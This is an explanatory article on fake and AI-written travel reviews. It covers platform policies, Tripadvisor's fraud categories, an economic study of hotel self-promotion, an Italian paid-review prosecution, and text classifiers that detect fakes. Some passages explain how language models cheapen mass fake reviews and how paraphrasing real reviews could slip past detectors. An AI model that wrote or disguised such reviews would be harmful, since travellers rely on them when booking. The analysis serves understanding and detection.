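# Synthetic and bot-generated reviews on tourism platforms, and how they distort ratings and engagement

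## What counts as a fake or synthetic travel review

Travellers post ratings and comments online about hotels, restaurants, tours and attractions. Other travellers read these reviews before they book, and the sites that host them use the scores to decide which businesses appear near the top of a list. A review is fake if someone posts it to manipulate a business's reputation without having had the experience, or while hiding a bias. It is synthetic if a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote all or most of the text, whether or not the trip took place. It comes from a bot if the account's posting, liking or sharing is wholly or partly automated. A review can fall into more than one of these categories.

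### How a review reaches a reader

Platforms differ in whom they allow to post reviews. Open platforms, such as Tripadvisor and Yelp, do not require proof of purchase. Under Tripadvisor's *Content Integrity Policy*, reviewers certify that they are describing their own experience, and the company seeks no third-party verification. If twelve people share a restaurant table, all twelve may review the dinner, regardless of who paid. According to Tripadvisor's (2025) letter to the European Commission, nearly all reviewers post anonymously, and they have up to a year to do so.

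The company wrote that letter to oppose an Italian bill that would require reviewers to prove their identity and purchase, so it has a stake in the argument. The letter's examples are still useful. In one, a traveller sees mice in a hotel dining room and decides not to eat there. In another, a restaurant refuses to let a same-sex couple in. The traveller and the couple have no receipts, but they know something a future guest would want to know.

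A booking-verified platform accepts reviews only from people who booked through it. Booking.com's *Content guidelines* limit reviews to the site's own customers. Guests who check in but leave early can still write one, but those whose reservation is cancelled before check-in receive no questionnaire. Expedia Group, which runs Expedia, Hotels.com, ebookers and the holiday-rental site Vrbo, has similar rules. ebookers' *Content guidelines* (2026) give guests six months to write a review and allow the company to ask for evidence of the stay.

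A booking check confirms a transaction but is little evidence that the reviewer is impartial. Airbnb expressly forbids hosts to accept a fake reservation in exchange for a positive review, a rule aimed at false reviews backed by real booking records. Tripadvisor similarly argues in its letter that some businesses issue receipts for visits that never happened. Still, a false review on a booking-verified site requires at least a reservation that looks genuine, while one on an open platform requires only an account.

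The two kinds of platform do not keep their content entirely separate. ebookers also displays activity reviews from the travel sites Viator and GetYourGuide without verifying them. Until a property receives its first verified review, ebookers shows an average score from other travel websites. It labels all of this material, but a reader who looks only at the score may miss the label.

Once a review passes the platform's screening, it counts toward a listing's score. Tripadvisor uses a scale of one to five "bubbles", its version of stars, and the average rating travellers submitted in 2024 was 4.42. For a listing with that score, a new five-bubble review is 0.58 above the average and a one-bubble review is 3.42 below it, so in a simple average it takes about six five-bubble reviews to offset a single one-bubble review.

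Expedia Group collects overall scores from 1 to 5, converts them to a scale out of 10 and takes a simple average. It normally drops accommodation reviews after three years. Booking.com also used a simple three-year average until January 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives recent reviews more weight. *The weight of a review* (2025) examines this change. According to Holidu's *How does Booking.com calculate the review score?*, guests have 90 days to give an overall score from 1 to 10, and the site still counts three years of scores but gives the newest the most weight. A review posted this week, honest or not, therefore affects the score more than one from two years ago.

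The score then affects the listing's rank among, say, all hotels in Lisbon. Tripadvisor's popularity index uses the quality, quantity and recency of reviews, according to Hospitality Net's *How your TripAdvisor ranking is calculated*. Only Tripadvisor knows the weights. A hotel with newer or more numerous reviews can rank above one with a higher rating. Visitors see a different order by default, called "Best Value", which also takes into account price, availability and the visitor's own preferences and recent activity, according to Hospitality Today's *How your TripAdvisor ranking is calculated*.

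A fake five-bubble review can help with all three parts of the index because it usually raises the average rating, it adds one to the review count, and it is new.

### Three separate questions

Public discussion of "fake AI reviews" tends to run together three things that need different evidence:

- Did the trip happen? More exactly, did the reviewer have the experience that the review describes? Booking records, receipts and location data bear on this.
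- Did a machine write the text? The wording is the main evidence.
- Does a person run the account? The timing and pattern of its activity bear on this.

An answer to one is at best a weak hint about the others. The table gives the main combinations.

| Did the trip happen? | Did a machine write the text? | Does a person run the account? | Example | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | A guest types up her three nights in a Lisbon guesthouse | Honest review |
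| Yes | Yes | Yes | A Korean guest writes notes on his stay in Rome and has a chatbot turn them into polished English | Synthetic, not fake |
| Yes | No | Yes | A hotel manager's brother really does stay there, then posts five stars without mentioning the tie | Fake |
| No | No | Yes | A café owner writes a one-star review of the café next door, where he has never eaten | Fake |
| No | Yes | Yes | A worker at a review-selling firm pastes in chatbot text about a resort she has never seen | Fake and synthetic |
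| No | Yes | No | A program generates restaurant reviews and posts them through fifty accounts | Fake, synthetic and from bots |
| Yes | No | No | A travel writer's own trip reports go out through an account that a scheduling program runs | From a bot, not fake |

The second and third rows are the hardest to classify. A detector of machine-written text would probably flag the Korean guest's review, although everything in it is true. The review by the manager's brother would pass both the detector and a booking check, because he wrote it himself and slept in the room. It is fake because he hides his relationship to the manager.

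The boundary of "synthetic" is not sharp. A guest who asks a chatbot to correct her spelling has still written the review. If she gives it four bullet points and posts the resulting paragraph, the model has written most of the text. Machine translation falls between these cases, because the observations and their order are hers but every word comes from the machine. The finished text seldom records which of these happened, so anyone who counts synthetic reviews has to decide which uses to include, and two counts may differ for that reason alone.

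### Tripadvisor's definition and its four categories

Much of the available data on fake travel reviews comes from Tripadvisor, so its definition matters more than most. In its letter to the Commission, the company defines a fake review as one from somebody "knowingly submitting biased or non-firsthand content" to manipulate a property's reputation on the site. This definition depends on the reviewer's knowledge and purpose and on whether the content is biased or second-hand, but not on who or what wrote the text.

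An earlier version was looser. In its transparency report on 2022, Tripadvisor (2023) called a review fake if the reviewer was biased in some way or had no personal experience of the business, and the basic definition mentioned neither knowledge nor purpose. Read literally, that would cover a guest who confuses two neighbouring restaurants and reviews the wrong one. The same report sets out four categories:

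- **Boosting:** someone connected to a business, such as an owner, employee or family member, posts a positive review of it.
- **Vandalism:** someone connected to a competitor posts a deliberately malicious review, to lower a business's ranking or discredit it.
- **Member fraud:** a user knowingly or maliciously breaks the site's rules, possibly to affect a property's ranking, but acts alone and without influence from any listed property.
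- **Paid reviews:** a business hires a person or firm to raise its ranking with positive reviews.

Tripadvisor classifies fake reviews partly by who is behind them. A diner who invents a case of food poisoning because of a personal grudge commits member fraud, but the same review counts as vandalism if a competing restaurant got him to write it. To classify a review correctly, Tripadvisor therefore has to know about the reviewer's connections, which the text rarely reveals.

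Incentives also make it harder to define a fake review. Tripadvisor prohibits incentivised reviews, which businesses obtain by offering customers a discount, a free drink or entry to a contest. It also acts against schemes in which a hotel or restaurant rewards staff who are named in reviews. Becky Foley, the company's head of trust and safety, said in a CNBC interview, republished as NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, that employees in these schemes get their mother, best friend or cousin to write reviews that name them. A waiter who asks satisfied diners to name him in a review is doing something milder, and their praise may be sincere. Foley said the company's stricter stance on incentives was one reason its count of fakes had risen.

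Expedia Group treats incentives differently. It forbids properties from offering them, but may itself give travellers a coupon or loyalty points for a review, positive or negative, and says it labels these reviews. Its definition of a fake review also differs. ebookers describes fakes as reviews that do not reflect a genuine travel experience and that aim to mislead other travellers. Read literally, this does not cover a review by a manager's brother who did stay at the hotel, but the company's examples also include any review that a property solicits or leaves for itself. Percentages of "fake reviews" from different platforms are therefore not directly comparable.

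### Why platforms remove machine-written reviews from real guests

Foley told CNBC that most AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor are not fake, and that most come from regular travellers who use the technology to polish their writing. Tripadvisor still removes AI-written reviews, and took down more than 200,000 in 2024.

Tripadvisor's main stated reason for removing these reviews is usefulness to readers. In the press release for its 2025 transparency report, Tripadvisor (2025) said that removal spares readers a "sea of sameness" and lets them find individual insights. A chatbot asked to improve a review may well remove the odd details that made it worth reading, such as a lift that stops at the fourth floor. Tripadvisor also said in the release that it wants to prevent misleading content and keep readers' trust. This second reason is harder to reconcile with Foley's view that the typical author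 is an honest guest. Foley also said that the company does not allow such reviews for now, which leaves room for a change of policy.

Her claim about who writes them is plausible, since a traveller with a phone can easily tidy up a paragraph. But it rests on company data that outsiders cannot check. Even Tripadvisor cannot be certain that a model wrote the text or that the author really went, because the site asks for no proof of a visit. To judge whether the author went, it can use the account's history and behaviour, which is more than any outside researcher has, but it also has a commercial interest in concluding that they did. Expedia Group or Booking.com could test the claim better, because each can match a suspect review to a reservation.

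Expedia Group has also banned AI-generated reviews. In February 2024, Expedia's *Content Guidelines* (2024) required only that a review relate to a real experience. By May 2026, Hotels.com's *Content guidelines* (2026) added that a review "must not be generated using AI", and ebookers has the same clause. The rule applies even when the company can confirm the booking, so it covers more than invented trips. Neither document explains whether translation or polishing counts as generation, and both advise guests to use good grammar and spelling. That advice gives people writing in a second language a reason to use AI for help, which the ban discourages.

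Platforms can point to public support for such bans. Yelp's trust and safety report for 2024 cites a finding that 88% of review readers think platforms should not allow AI-generated reviews. As Yelp reports it, the figure does not separate reviews of invented visits from AI-polished accounts of real ones, and readers might judge the two differently.

If Foley is even roughly right, most machine-written reviews are true, so counting them is a poor way to measure fraud.

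### Terms for measuring the problem

Engagement means measurable reactions to content, such as views, likes, shares, comments and "useful" votes. Tripadvisor, for instance, found that users were at least ten times more likely to click on reviews describing a serious safety incident than on other reviews. Bots can also produce engagement, so a high count does not prove that many people were interested.

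A detector's sensitivity is the share of fake (or synthetic) reviews that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest (or human-written) reviews that it wrongly flags. Suppose 80 of 1,000 hotel reviews are fake, close to the 8% that Tripadvisor reported for 2024. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 72 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 46 of the 920 honest reviews, so nearly four in ten of the reviews it flags are honest. If only 10 of the 1,000 were fake, the same detector would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 50.

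Whether a detector has made an error depends on which of the three questions it is used to answer. Flagging the Korean guest's polished review is correct if the goal is to find synthetic text, but a false positive if the goal is to find fake reviews.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector gives a random fake review a higher score than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three fake restaurant reviews suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible fake-honest pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUC doesn't set a cut-off, so a platform still has to choose the score above which it removes a review, and that choice determines the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

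Difference-in-differences is a method for estimating the effect of an event. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Imagine that one city starts to fine hotels for fake reviews, and that its average hotel rating falls from 4.40 to 4.20 over the next year. In a similar city without fines, the average falls from 4.40 to 4.35. The estimated effect of the fines is the first change minus the second:

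(4.20 − 4.40) − (4.35 − 4.40) = −0.15

The method uses the second city to estimate what would have happened in the first without the fines. The estimate could be wrong if something else affected only one of the cities. For example, if a long transport strike spoiled holidays only in the first city, the method would attribute the resulting bad reviews to the fines.

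## Who produces fake travel reviews, and why

People with a tie to the business write most of the fake reviews that Tripadvisor detects. This practice, called boosting, made up 54% of them in 2024. The rest come from users acting on their own, brokers who sell reviews, and rival businesses.

### Owners and managers

An owner who praises his own guesthouse on an open platform needs only an email address and a few minutes, and may rise in the local ranking. The opportunity is greater where visitors know little about the place. Tripadvisor's *Review Transparency Report* (2023) describes an unprecedented amount of fraud in Qatar in 2022, the year of the men's football World Cup. The company says such events give dishonest owners an opportunity because they bring crowds to a little-visited destination whose language most of the visitors do not speak.

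The main risk is exposure. In the interview that NBC DFW republished, Foley said Tripadvisor leaves offenders on the site but lowers their ranking for a year. Repeat offenders also get a red badge on their listing that warns travellers about the deception. According to Tripadvisor (2023), the company penalised the rankings of more than 33,000 businesses for fraud in 2022 and issued 341 red badges, so nearly all the businesses it caught avoided the public warning.

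### Bonuses for staff mentions

Many hotel managers consider it ordinary personnel management to reward staff whom guests praise by name. Hospitality Net's *Are Online Review Sites Driving a Resurgence of Great Service at Hotels?*, a trade article that promotes the review-analysis company Revinate, describes general managers who applaud these employees at morning meetings and often give them a spot bonus. One Mile at a Time's blog post *To What Degree Should Hotels Solicit Online Reviews?* relays an old, second-hand claim that Hyatt paid employees $25 in cash for each online review that named them.

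The same blogger describes a hotel employee in Dubai who begged for a review that named her. The service had been excellent, so the review would have been sincere, though the begging soured the stay. But such a bonus pays the same for invented praise. At $25 a mention, an employee who gets four relatives to post made-up reviews earns $100. If Tripadvisor notices, it penalizes the hotel, whose manager may not have known about the fake reviews.

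In 2024 Tripadvisor removed 360,000 reviews that it linked to employee incentive programmes. These probably include both invented and sincere reviews, which the total does not separate. Brokers accounted for fewer, about 130,000, or 4.8% of the 2.7 million fake reviews Tripadvisor detected that year. The company also warned around 9,000 businesses over incentives to customers or staff.

### Rivals, and how economists estimated their attacks

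A fake one-star review helps a rival only if the two businesses compete for the same travellers, as two hotels on the same street do. But Foley called it a misconception that most fake reviews are attacks by competitors. Such attacks are hard to count because a competent one reads like a complaint from an unhappy guest.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) estimated manipulation without judging any single review, by comparing reviews of the same hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia. Posting a fake review on Expedia required a booking from the previous six months, which cost money and left a credit-card record. If hotels fake reviews, most of the fakes should therefore appear on Tripadvisor.

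The hotels in the sample averaged 3.52 stars on Tripadvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but comparing these averages would not be enough to detect fake reviews, because Tripadvisor's users may just have been harsher. So the economists asked whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels with more reason to cheat. This is an unusual difference-in-differences, because it compares sites and kinds of hotel, with no comparison over time.

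An independent hotel whose owner has no other property has more reason to post fake reviews than a hotel that shares an owner or brand with others, because a fake review helps one hotel but exposure can hurt the whole group. Archon Hospitality, for example, owned 41 hotels in the cities studied. A fake review of its Fairfield Inn in Memphis would help only that hotel, while a scandal could hurt all 41. Something similar happened in Ireland, where an executive of the Clare Inn solicited positive reviews. Tripadvisor gave the hotel a red badge and also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group, even though they did not share a brand name. The owner of a single independent hotel risks only that hotel and keeps the profit.

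The appendix turns this reasoning into a small model of two competing hotels. Let *e* be the amount of fake praise a hotel posts about itself, *p* its price and δ the damage if someone exposes it. Let *t* measure how strongly guests prefer one hotel for reasons other than quality, such as location. One more unit of apparent quality wins the hotel 1/(2*t*) of the market, which is worth *p*/(2*t*). The total cost of faking is δ*e*²/2, so one more unit costs δ*e*. The hotel stops where the gain and the cost are equal:

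*e* = *p* / (2δ*t*)

In the model, a hotel with more to lose from being caught (a higher δ) posts fewer fake reviews of itself. The formula for fake reviews attacking a rival is the same, but with a separate term for the damage from being caught posting those. Guests can work this out and discount reviews accordingly, so the fakes deceive nobody. Hotels still post them because guests would also discount an honest hotel's reviews and underrate it.

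Mayzlin and colleagues distinguished a hotel's ownership from its brand. A hotel with a Hampton Inn sign may belong to a large company or to one person, and guests can rarely tell which. To find fake negative reviews of rivals, they looked at hotels within 500 metres of each other. A hotel has no reason to write bad reviews of itself, so if its one- and two-star reviews on Tripadvisor depend on who owns a neighbouring hotel, that neighbour may have written some of them.

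The data come from October 2011 and cover hotels in the 25th to 75th largest US cities, excluding Las Vegas, where many reviewers write about the casino. The final sample has 2,931 hotels reviewed on both sites, with 350,485 reviews on Tripadvisor and 123,569 on Expedia. About three quarters of the hotels had a neighbouring hotel. The estimates control for each hotel's city, age, class, official star rating, type of location and some of its facilities.

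The table gives the main results. The "gap" is the share of such reviews on Tripadvisor minus the share on Expedia.

| Feature | Reviews compared | Change in the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel is independent | Five-star | +2.4 |
| Its owner has several hotels | Five-star | −3.1 |
| It has a neighbour | One- and two-star | +3.0 |
| It has an independent neighbour | One- and two-star | +1.7 |
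| It has a neighbour whose owner has several hotels | One- and two-star | −2.5 |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on Tripadvisor, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two. Independent hotels with small owners had about seven extra five-star reviews compared with chain hotels with large owners, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (2.4 + 3.1). Hotels next to an independent with a small owner had about six extra one- or two-star reviews compared with isolated hotels, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (3.0 + 1.7). The 1.7 is the least certain of these estimates because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

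Such gaps could also arise if Tripadvisor's users like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. Tripadvisor gave roughly this explanation in 2012, when the study was still a working paper with slightly different figures. Its spokesman Kevin Carter told the trade news site PhocusWire that travellers appreciate the personal service and value of certain smaller properties. He added that the large number of reviews gives them a complete picture, and that 98% of respondents in a survey had found the site's hotel reviews accurate. The survey result is weak evidence because Tripadvisor commissioned the survey and recruited the respondents through a pop-up on its own site.

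The argument from taste is a fair objection to the five-star result. When Mayzlin and colleagues added controls for hotel characteristics, the five-star effects shrank by about half, and characteristics they could not measure might explain some of the rest. When they also allowed for separate tastes for each of the ten largest chains, the effect of being independent was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of ownership remained. The objection is much weaker against the neighbour result. For taste to explain it, Tripadvisor's users would have to mark down a Fairfield Inn because the Days Inn next door belonged to an individual rather than a large company, and do so more than Expedia's users did. The neighbour estimates also held up much better when the controls were added. When the researchers used the booking site Orbitz instead of Expedia, the pattern was similar but some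 effects were smaller.

The design cannot estimate the total number of fake reviews, because it detects only differences between kinds of hotel. If every hotel on Tripadvisor had posted ten fake reviews about itself, the method would have missed them all. It also cannot identify any particular review as fake, and the data contain no bookings, so they cannot show how much guests and competitors were harmed. The numbers are from 2011, long before language models could write a passable review.

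Chains have less reason to cheat on this account, but some of their hotels have also come under suspicion. The British consumer organisation Which? compared ten Travelodges with ten Premier Inns for *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push world's best hotels up the rankings*. At two of the Travelodges, 48% and 40% of the five-star reviews came from people who had never reviewed anywhere else, a much higher share than among three-star reviews. An unusually good stay might also prompt a first review, so this is only a reason to investigate. But Tripadvisor told Which? that one of the Travelodges, in Wembley, had previously received a red badge.

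### PromoSalento and the trade in paid reviews

Brokers supply fake reviews to businesses that would rather not write their own. An Italian criminal case shows in unusual detail how one broker worked.

PromoSalento, an unregistered business that sold fake reviews, emailed hotels and restaurants in Italy. *Scrivere recensioni false è un crimine* (Cavallaro, 2018) lists its prices as €100 for ten positive reviews and €240 for thirty. According to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor heralds landmark moment as fake reviews business is busted*, Tripadvisor blocked or removed more than 1,000 of its attempts to post reviews, across hundreds of properties. The seller kept changing usernames and email addresses, but Tripadvisor's investigators linked the submissions through details such as IP addresses, browser types and screen resolutions.

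The prosecution began when a restaurateur in Trieste who had received one of the emails complained, and the Italian postal and communications police opened an investigation. They identified the seller and, according to Cavallaro, the cash machine where the seller withdrew the restaurants' payments. Tripadvisor joined the case as a civil claimant and handed over its evidence. In The Caterer's *Finding the fraudsters*, a company representative attributed the outcome to the police's willingness to take the case.

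In the summer of 2018 the Criminal Court of Lecce sentenced PromoSalento's owner to nine months in prison, which it did not suspend because he or she had earlier convictions for fraud. The court also ordered a payment of about €8,000. TripAdvisor's *Jail time for review fraudsters* (2018) describes it as costs and damages, while Cavallaro writes that it matched the proceeds of the scheme. If Cavallaro is right, the sum fits the price list, since a thousand reviews at €8 each come to €8,000. Consulenza Legale Italia's *False recensioni online* notes that this was a first-instance conviction, which could be appealed.

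The offence was impersonation, which concerns the false identities rather than the false praise. Malagnino (2019) argues in *Sostituzione di persona e web* that one person who praises the same restaurant under several nicknames commits the offence, but several people who each post one false review under their own nickname may not. The restaurant that pays may also escape liability unless prosecutors can show it knew the seller would pose as several people. On this reading, a broker who divides the work among many writers runs less legal risk than PromoSalento's owner did.

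Most brokers seem to have risked the likely loss of their accounts and customers rather than prison. By 2018 Tripadvisor had stopped more than 60 paid-review companies in three years, but it had never before seen anyone go to jail for writing fake reviews. There were plenty of replacements. Business Insider India reported that Tripadvisor identified 65 new paid-review sites in 2020 alone and blocked submissions from 372 in total.

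### Where paid reviews come from

The countries that supply the most paid reviews change from one Tripadvisor report to the next. In 2020 Tripadvisor removed paid reviews from 131 countries. India ranked first after a sudden increase, and Russia was outside the top ten. In 2022 Tripadvisor counted 24,521 paid reviews, and nearly half came from India, Russia, the United States, Türkiye, Italy and Vietnam. When NBC DFW reported that "most" came from India, it can only have meant that India supplied more than any other country, because all six together supplied less than half. In 2024 more than a third came from Indonesia and Vietnam. Foley said that most paid reviews originate in Asia, which supplied only 17% of real submissions that year.

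These figures show where the writers are, but the businesses they praise may be anywhere. Business Insider India made the same point about the Indian increase in 2020. Some sellers also hide their IP addresses, so the apparent country may be wrong.

Detection can change the order of countries on the list. Foley said that Tripadvisor's investigators pose as brokers, and that once a writer posts a paid review for them, they can trace that person's earlier ones. One successful operation in Jakarta could therefore add many older reviews to Indonesia's total. The number of paid reviews that Tripadvisor detected rose about fivefold between 2022 and 2024, and it is hard to say how much of the shift from India to Indonesia and Vietnam reflects changes in the trade and how much reflects where investigators succeeded.

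### What language models change

PromoSalento charged €8 to €10 a review. On Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, Mayzlin and colleagues found people offering to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5. Those prices covered the writing, the account, the risk and the seller's profit. A language model removes most of the cost of writing. If a model charged $10 per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for text, a 150-word review would take about 200 tokens and cost a fifth of a cent.

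Using a language model saves more as the number of fake reviews grows. Mayzlin and colleagues assumed that each additional fake costs more to write than the last. An owner can write the first one in a natural voice, but the thirtieth has to differ from the 29 before it, or the platform may notice. PromoSalento's reviews shared an excessive use of adjectives, which Tripadvisor's investigators noticed. A model can produce thirty versions with different guests, complaints and styles for almost nothing. It also writes fluently in many languages, so a broker in Hanoi can sell a Lisbon hotel fake reviews in German without hiring a German speaker.

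AI-generated reviews can still be repetitive, however. In *How AI bots are deceiving travelers*, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott repeats an account from Nicky Zhu, a product manager at an AI accessory company. Zhu found 47 consecutive five-star reviews of a beachfront resort that all mentioned the same nearby restaurant, which had closed two years earlier. Zhu took this as a sign of AI, although human writers copying from one brief could make the same mistake.

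Using a language model to write fake reviews removes only some of the obstacles to posting them. On an open platform, a seller still needs accounts, and an account with no history attracts suspicion. Mayzlin and colleagues list the alternatives as paying someone who already has a review history or building one up as camouflage. A model can write the camouflage reviews too, but it cannot make a new account older. Better prose also would not have hidden the devices that linked PromoSalento's submissions, or stopped the restaurateur in Trieste from complaining. On a booking-verified platform, each fake also needs a reservation. If a hotel books its own €80 room and pays the site a 15% commission, it spends €12 and loses a night's use of the room, so the price of the text hardly matters.

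Brokers who sell thousands of reviews therefore gain the most from text generators, which save them wages and let them offer more languages. An owner who wants seven extra reviews saves only an evening's work and still runs the same risk of a ranking penalty.

### Do AI agents run the accounts?

Some people in the security business say that AI now runs the fake identities as well as writing their reviews. Rafay Baloch, head of the cybersecurity company REDSECLABS, told Elliott that companies use AI to seed whole discussion threads on Reddit and Quora, in which apparently neutral travellers promote particular hotels or airlines. Elliott also describes AI "sock puppets", invented people with believable histories who post on several platforms.

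This is plausible, since AI agents can operate a browser and keep up a conversation, and posting a thread on Reddit requires no booking. But Elliott's article offers little evidence for it. The article opens with Kishore Bitra, an engineer who booked a hotel in Hershey, Pennsylvania, because of its glowing reviews and found dirty sheets and a broken air conditioner. He then noticed that the reviews had all appeared in the same week, and concluded that AI agents controlled by reputation-management firms had posted them. A burst like that suggests coordination at most. The same pattern could come from a package of thirty reviews sold by a human broker, a week-long staff contest, or an email from the hotel to last month's guests.

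Elliott's own experience is the closest thing to first-hand evidence. He removed the comments section from a site he runs after what he calls a deluge of AI-generated positive reviews, but he does not explain how he knew a machine had written them or say whether people had posted them. Baloch may well have seen seeded threads in his work, but he also sells protection against online threats, and the article names no thread, account or client that readers could check. Elliott says only that some in the industry "may be" using these practices. In the PromoSalento case, by contrast, investigators had a price list, device records that tied the posts to one operator, and payments they could trace to a cash machine.

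## Detecting fake reviews from their text

A text detector needs labelled examples of fake and honest reviews, and good examples are hard to get. Sellers of fake reviews, such as PromoSalento, don't disclose which reviews they wrote, and people are poor at picking out fakes. Researchers have mostly produced the fakes themselves, at first with paid writers and later with language models. Their detectors often score above 90% on the resulting datasets but can do much worse on text from another source.

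### The Chicago hotel experiment

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the first large public collection of deliberately faked hotel reviews. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one dollar each to praise one of the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on Tripadvisor. Each worker saw the hotel's name and website and was told to imagine working in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a fake guest review that sounded real. The reviews averaged 116 words and took about eight minutes each to write.

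The honest reviews came from the same hotels' Tripadvisor pages. The researchers started with 6,977 and removed everything below five stars, along with very short and non-English reviews. They also dropped 1,607 reviews by first-time authors, whom they thought more likely to be spammers. From the remaining 2,124, they picked 400 of about the same length as the fakes. They could not confirm that any of these guests had stayed at the hotel, so the reviews labelled "truthful" are only probably truthful.

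Three student volunteers then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. The table compares the volunteers with several classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories.

| Judge or classifier | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 61.9% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| Student 2 | 56.9% | 18.8% | 5.0% |
| Student 3 | 53.1% | 36.3% | 30.0% |
| Parts of speech (nouns, verbs and so on) | 73.0% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
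| Psychological word lists | 76.8% | 77.5% | 24.0% |
| Single words | 88.4% | 90.3% | 13.5% |
| Single words and word pairs | 89.6% | 90.3% | 11.0% |
| Words, pairs and psychological lists | 89.8% | 89.8% | 10.2% |

All three students too often judged fake reviews to be genuine, and only the first did significantly better than chance. They also agreed with one another only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random.

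The classifiers were tested on all 800 reviews, but the students read only some of them, so the comparison is only approximate. In each round, a classifier was trained on reviews of 16 hotels and tested on reviews of the other four, so it could not succeed by memorising details of a particular hotel. Adding the psychological lists, which sort about 4,500 keywords into categories such as family, emotion and space, barely improved on the results from plain words and word pairs.

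The honest reviews used more words about the physical place, such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location", and more brackets and dollar signs. The fake reviews used "Chicago", "luxury", "vacation", "my husband" and "I" more often. Ott and colleagues connect this to evidence that liars struggle to invent spatial detail. Someone who has never seen the room can still write about who came along and why. The frequent "I" was more surprising because liars in earlier psychological studies had used it less than truthful people. The researchers guessed that the fake reviewers were trying to make their presence at the hotel more convincing.

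These clues come from fake reviews by strangers who were paid a dollar to write them using a website. But over half of the fake reviews that Tripadvisor detected in 2024 were boosting, in which people connected to a business review it favorably. A guesthouse owner knows the property better than any guest does, so a classifier that looks for missing spatial detail could easily pass the owner's review as genuine.

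In 2013 the team added 400 commissioned negative reviews and 400 real ones from six travel and review sites, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021). People did slightly better on the negative fakes than on the positive ones, with 61% accuracy against 57%. Researchers have reused the full set of 1,600 reviews many times.

### How a classifier turns a review into a score

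The best classifier in the Chicago experiment was a linear support vector machine. It would score a review such as "My husband loved the spa" by adding up weighted features of the text.

1. The program puts the text in lower case and splits it into single words and neighbouring pairs. This review has five words and four pairs, so it has nine features, each with a count of 1.
2. It scales the counts so that the squares of all the values add up to 1. Otherwise a long review would get a more extreme score just for being long. With nine equal features, each value becomes 1/3.
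3. It multiplies each value by a weight that it learned earlier and adds the results.

In symbols, with *x* for the values, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, positive weights point towards a fake and *b* is zero. The weights are 0.9 for "my", 0.5 for "husband", 0.4 for "spa", 0.6 for the pair "my husband" and zero for the rest. They add up to 2.4, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.8. This is above zero, so the program labels the review fake. "Small bathroom but quiet floor" also has nine features. If "small", "bathroom" and "floor" each have a weight of −0.6, its score is −0.6 and the program does not label it fake.

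During training, the program receives hundreds of labelled reviews and searches for weights that give fakes a score above zero and honest reviews a score below it, with as wide a gap between the two groups as possible. A platform that worries about false positives can raise the cut-off from zero to, say, 0.5, but it will then miss more fakes.

This calculation doesn't include any information about whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. The review "Small bathroom but quiet floor" scores −0.6 whether a guest or someone who has never been there wrote it.

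*Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) describes how research has since moved towards deep learning. For many newer detectors, researchers no longer choose the features by hand. Instead, they take a neural network already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on labelled reviews. The network still outputs a single score, but it represents each word in its context, so it can treat "small" differently in "small bathroom" and "no small achievement".

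### Detecting machine-written hotel reviews

In *Improving trust in online reviews*, Santos and Antonio (2025) kept the Chicago collection's 800 genuine reviews and replaced its 800 human-written fakes with 800 generated by four AI tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, ToolBaz and Chatsonic. They prompted the tools to imitate human writing, as a spammer would. Half of the new reviews were positive and half were negative.

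Ott and colleagues compared reviews of invented stays with reviews of stays that were probably real, all written by people. Santos and Antonio compared human-written reviews with machine-written ones, and their detector's data included no fake reviews written by people. The detector therefore detects whether a machine wrote a review, although the dataset labels the machine-written reviews "deceptive".

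The detector uses two kinds of features. The first is a weighted word count called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one review but rare in the others, so "shuttle" may count for much more than "the". The second is a set of measurements of the whole text. The researchers calculated 27 of these and kept 14, including the number of sentences, contractions and adjectives, several readability scores, and how positive and how subjective the wording was.

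Researchers trained twelve kinds of classifier on 80% of the reviews and tested them on the rest. The best one had an accuracy of 94.67% and a sensitivity of 93.29%. Calculating backwards from the published figures suggests that it caught 139 of 149 machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged 7 of 170 genuine ones, a false-positive rate of about 4%. Ten people who each sorted 20 reviews were right 60.5% of the time.

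The machine-written reviews were generally shorter and more repetitive, offered generic praise or complaints, and often used words like "overall" and "despite". The genuine reviews contained more dates, times and places, and expressed stronger feelings. Santos and Antonio did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

Simple word counts did better than more elaborate text representations, which the researchers attributed to the small dataset. Adding the whole-text measurements to TF-IDF raised the accuracy of the best classifiers by only two or three percentage points.

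The genuine reviews date from 2013 or earlier, so no chatbot can have written them. But the machine-written reviews are about a decade newer, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell older hotel reviews from newer ones, regardless of whether a human or a machine wrote them.

### Paraphrased reviews

A seller can also have a chatbot reword a real guest's review of another hotel, then post the result. The details that Ott's classifier associated with honesty, such as a small bathroom, may remain after the rewording.

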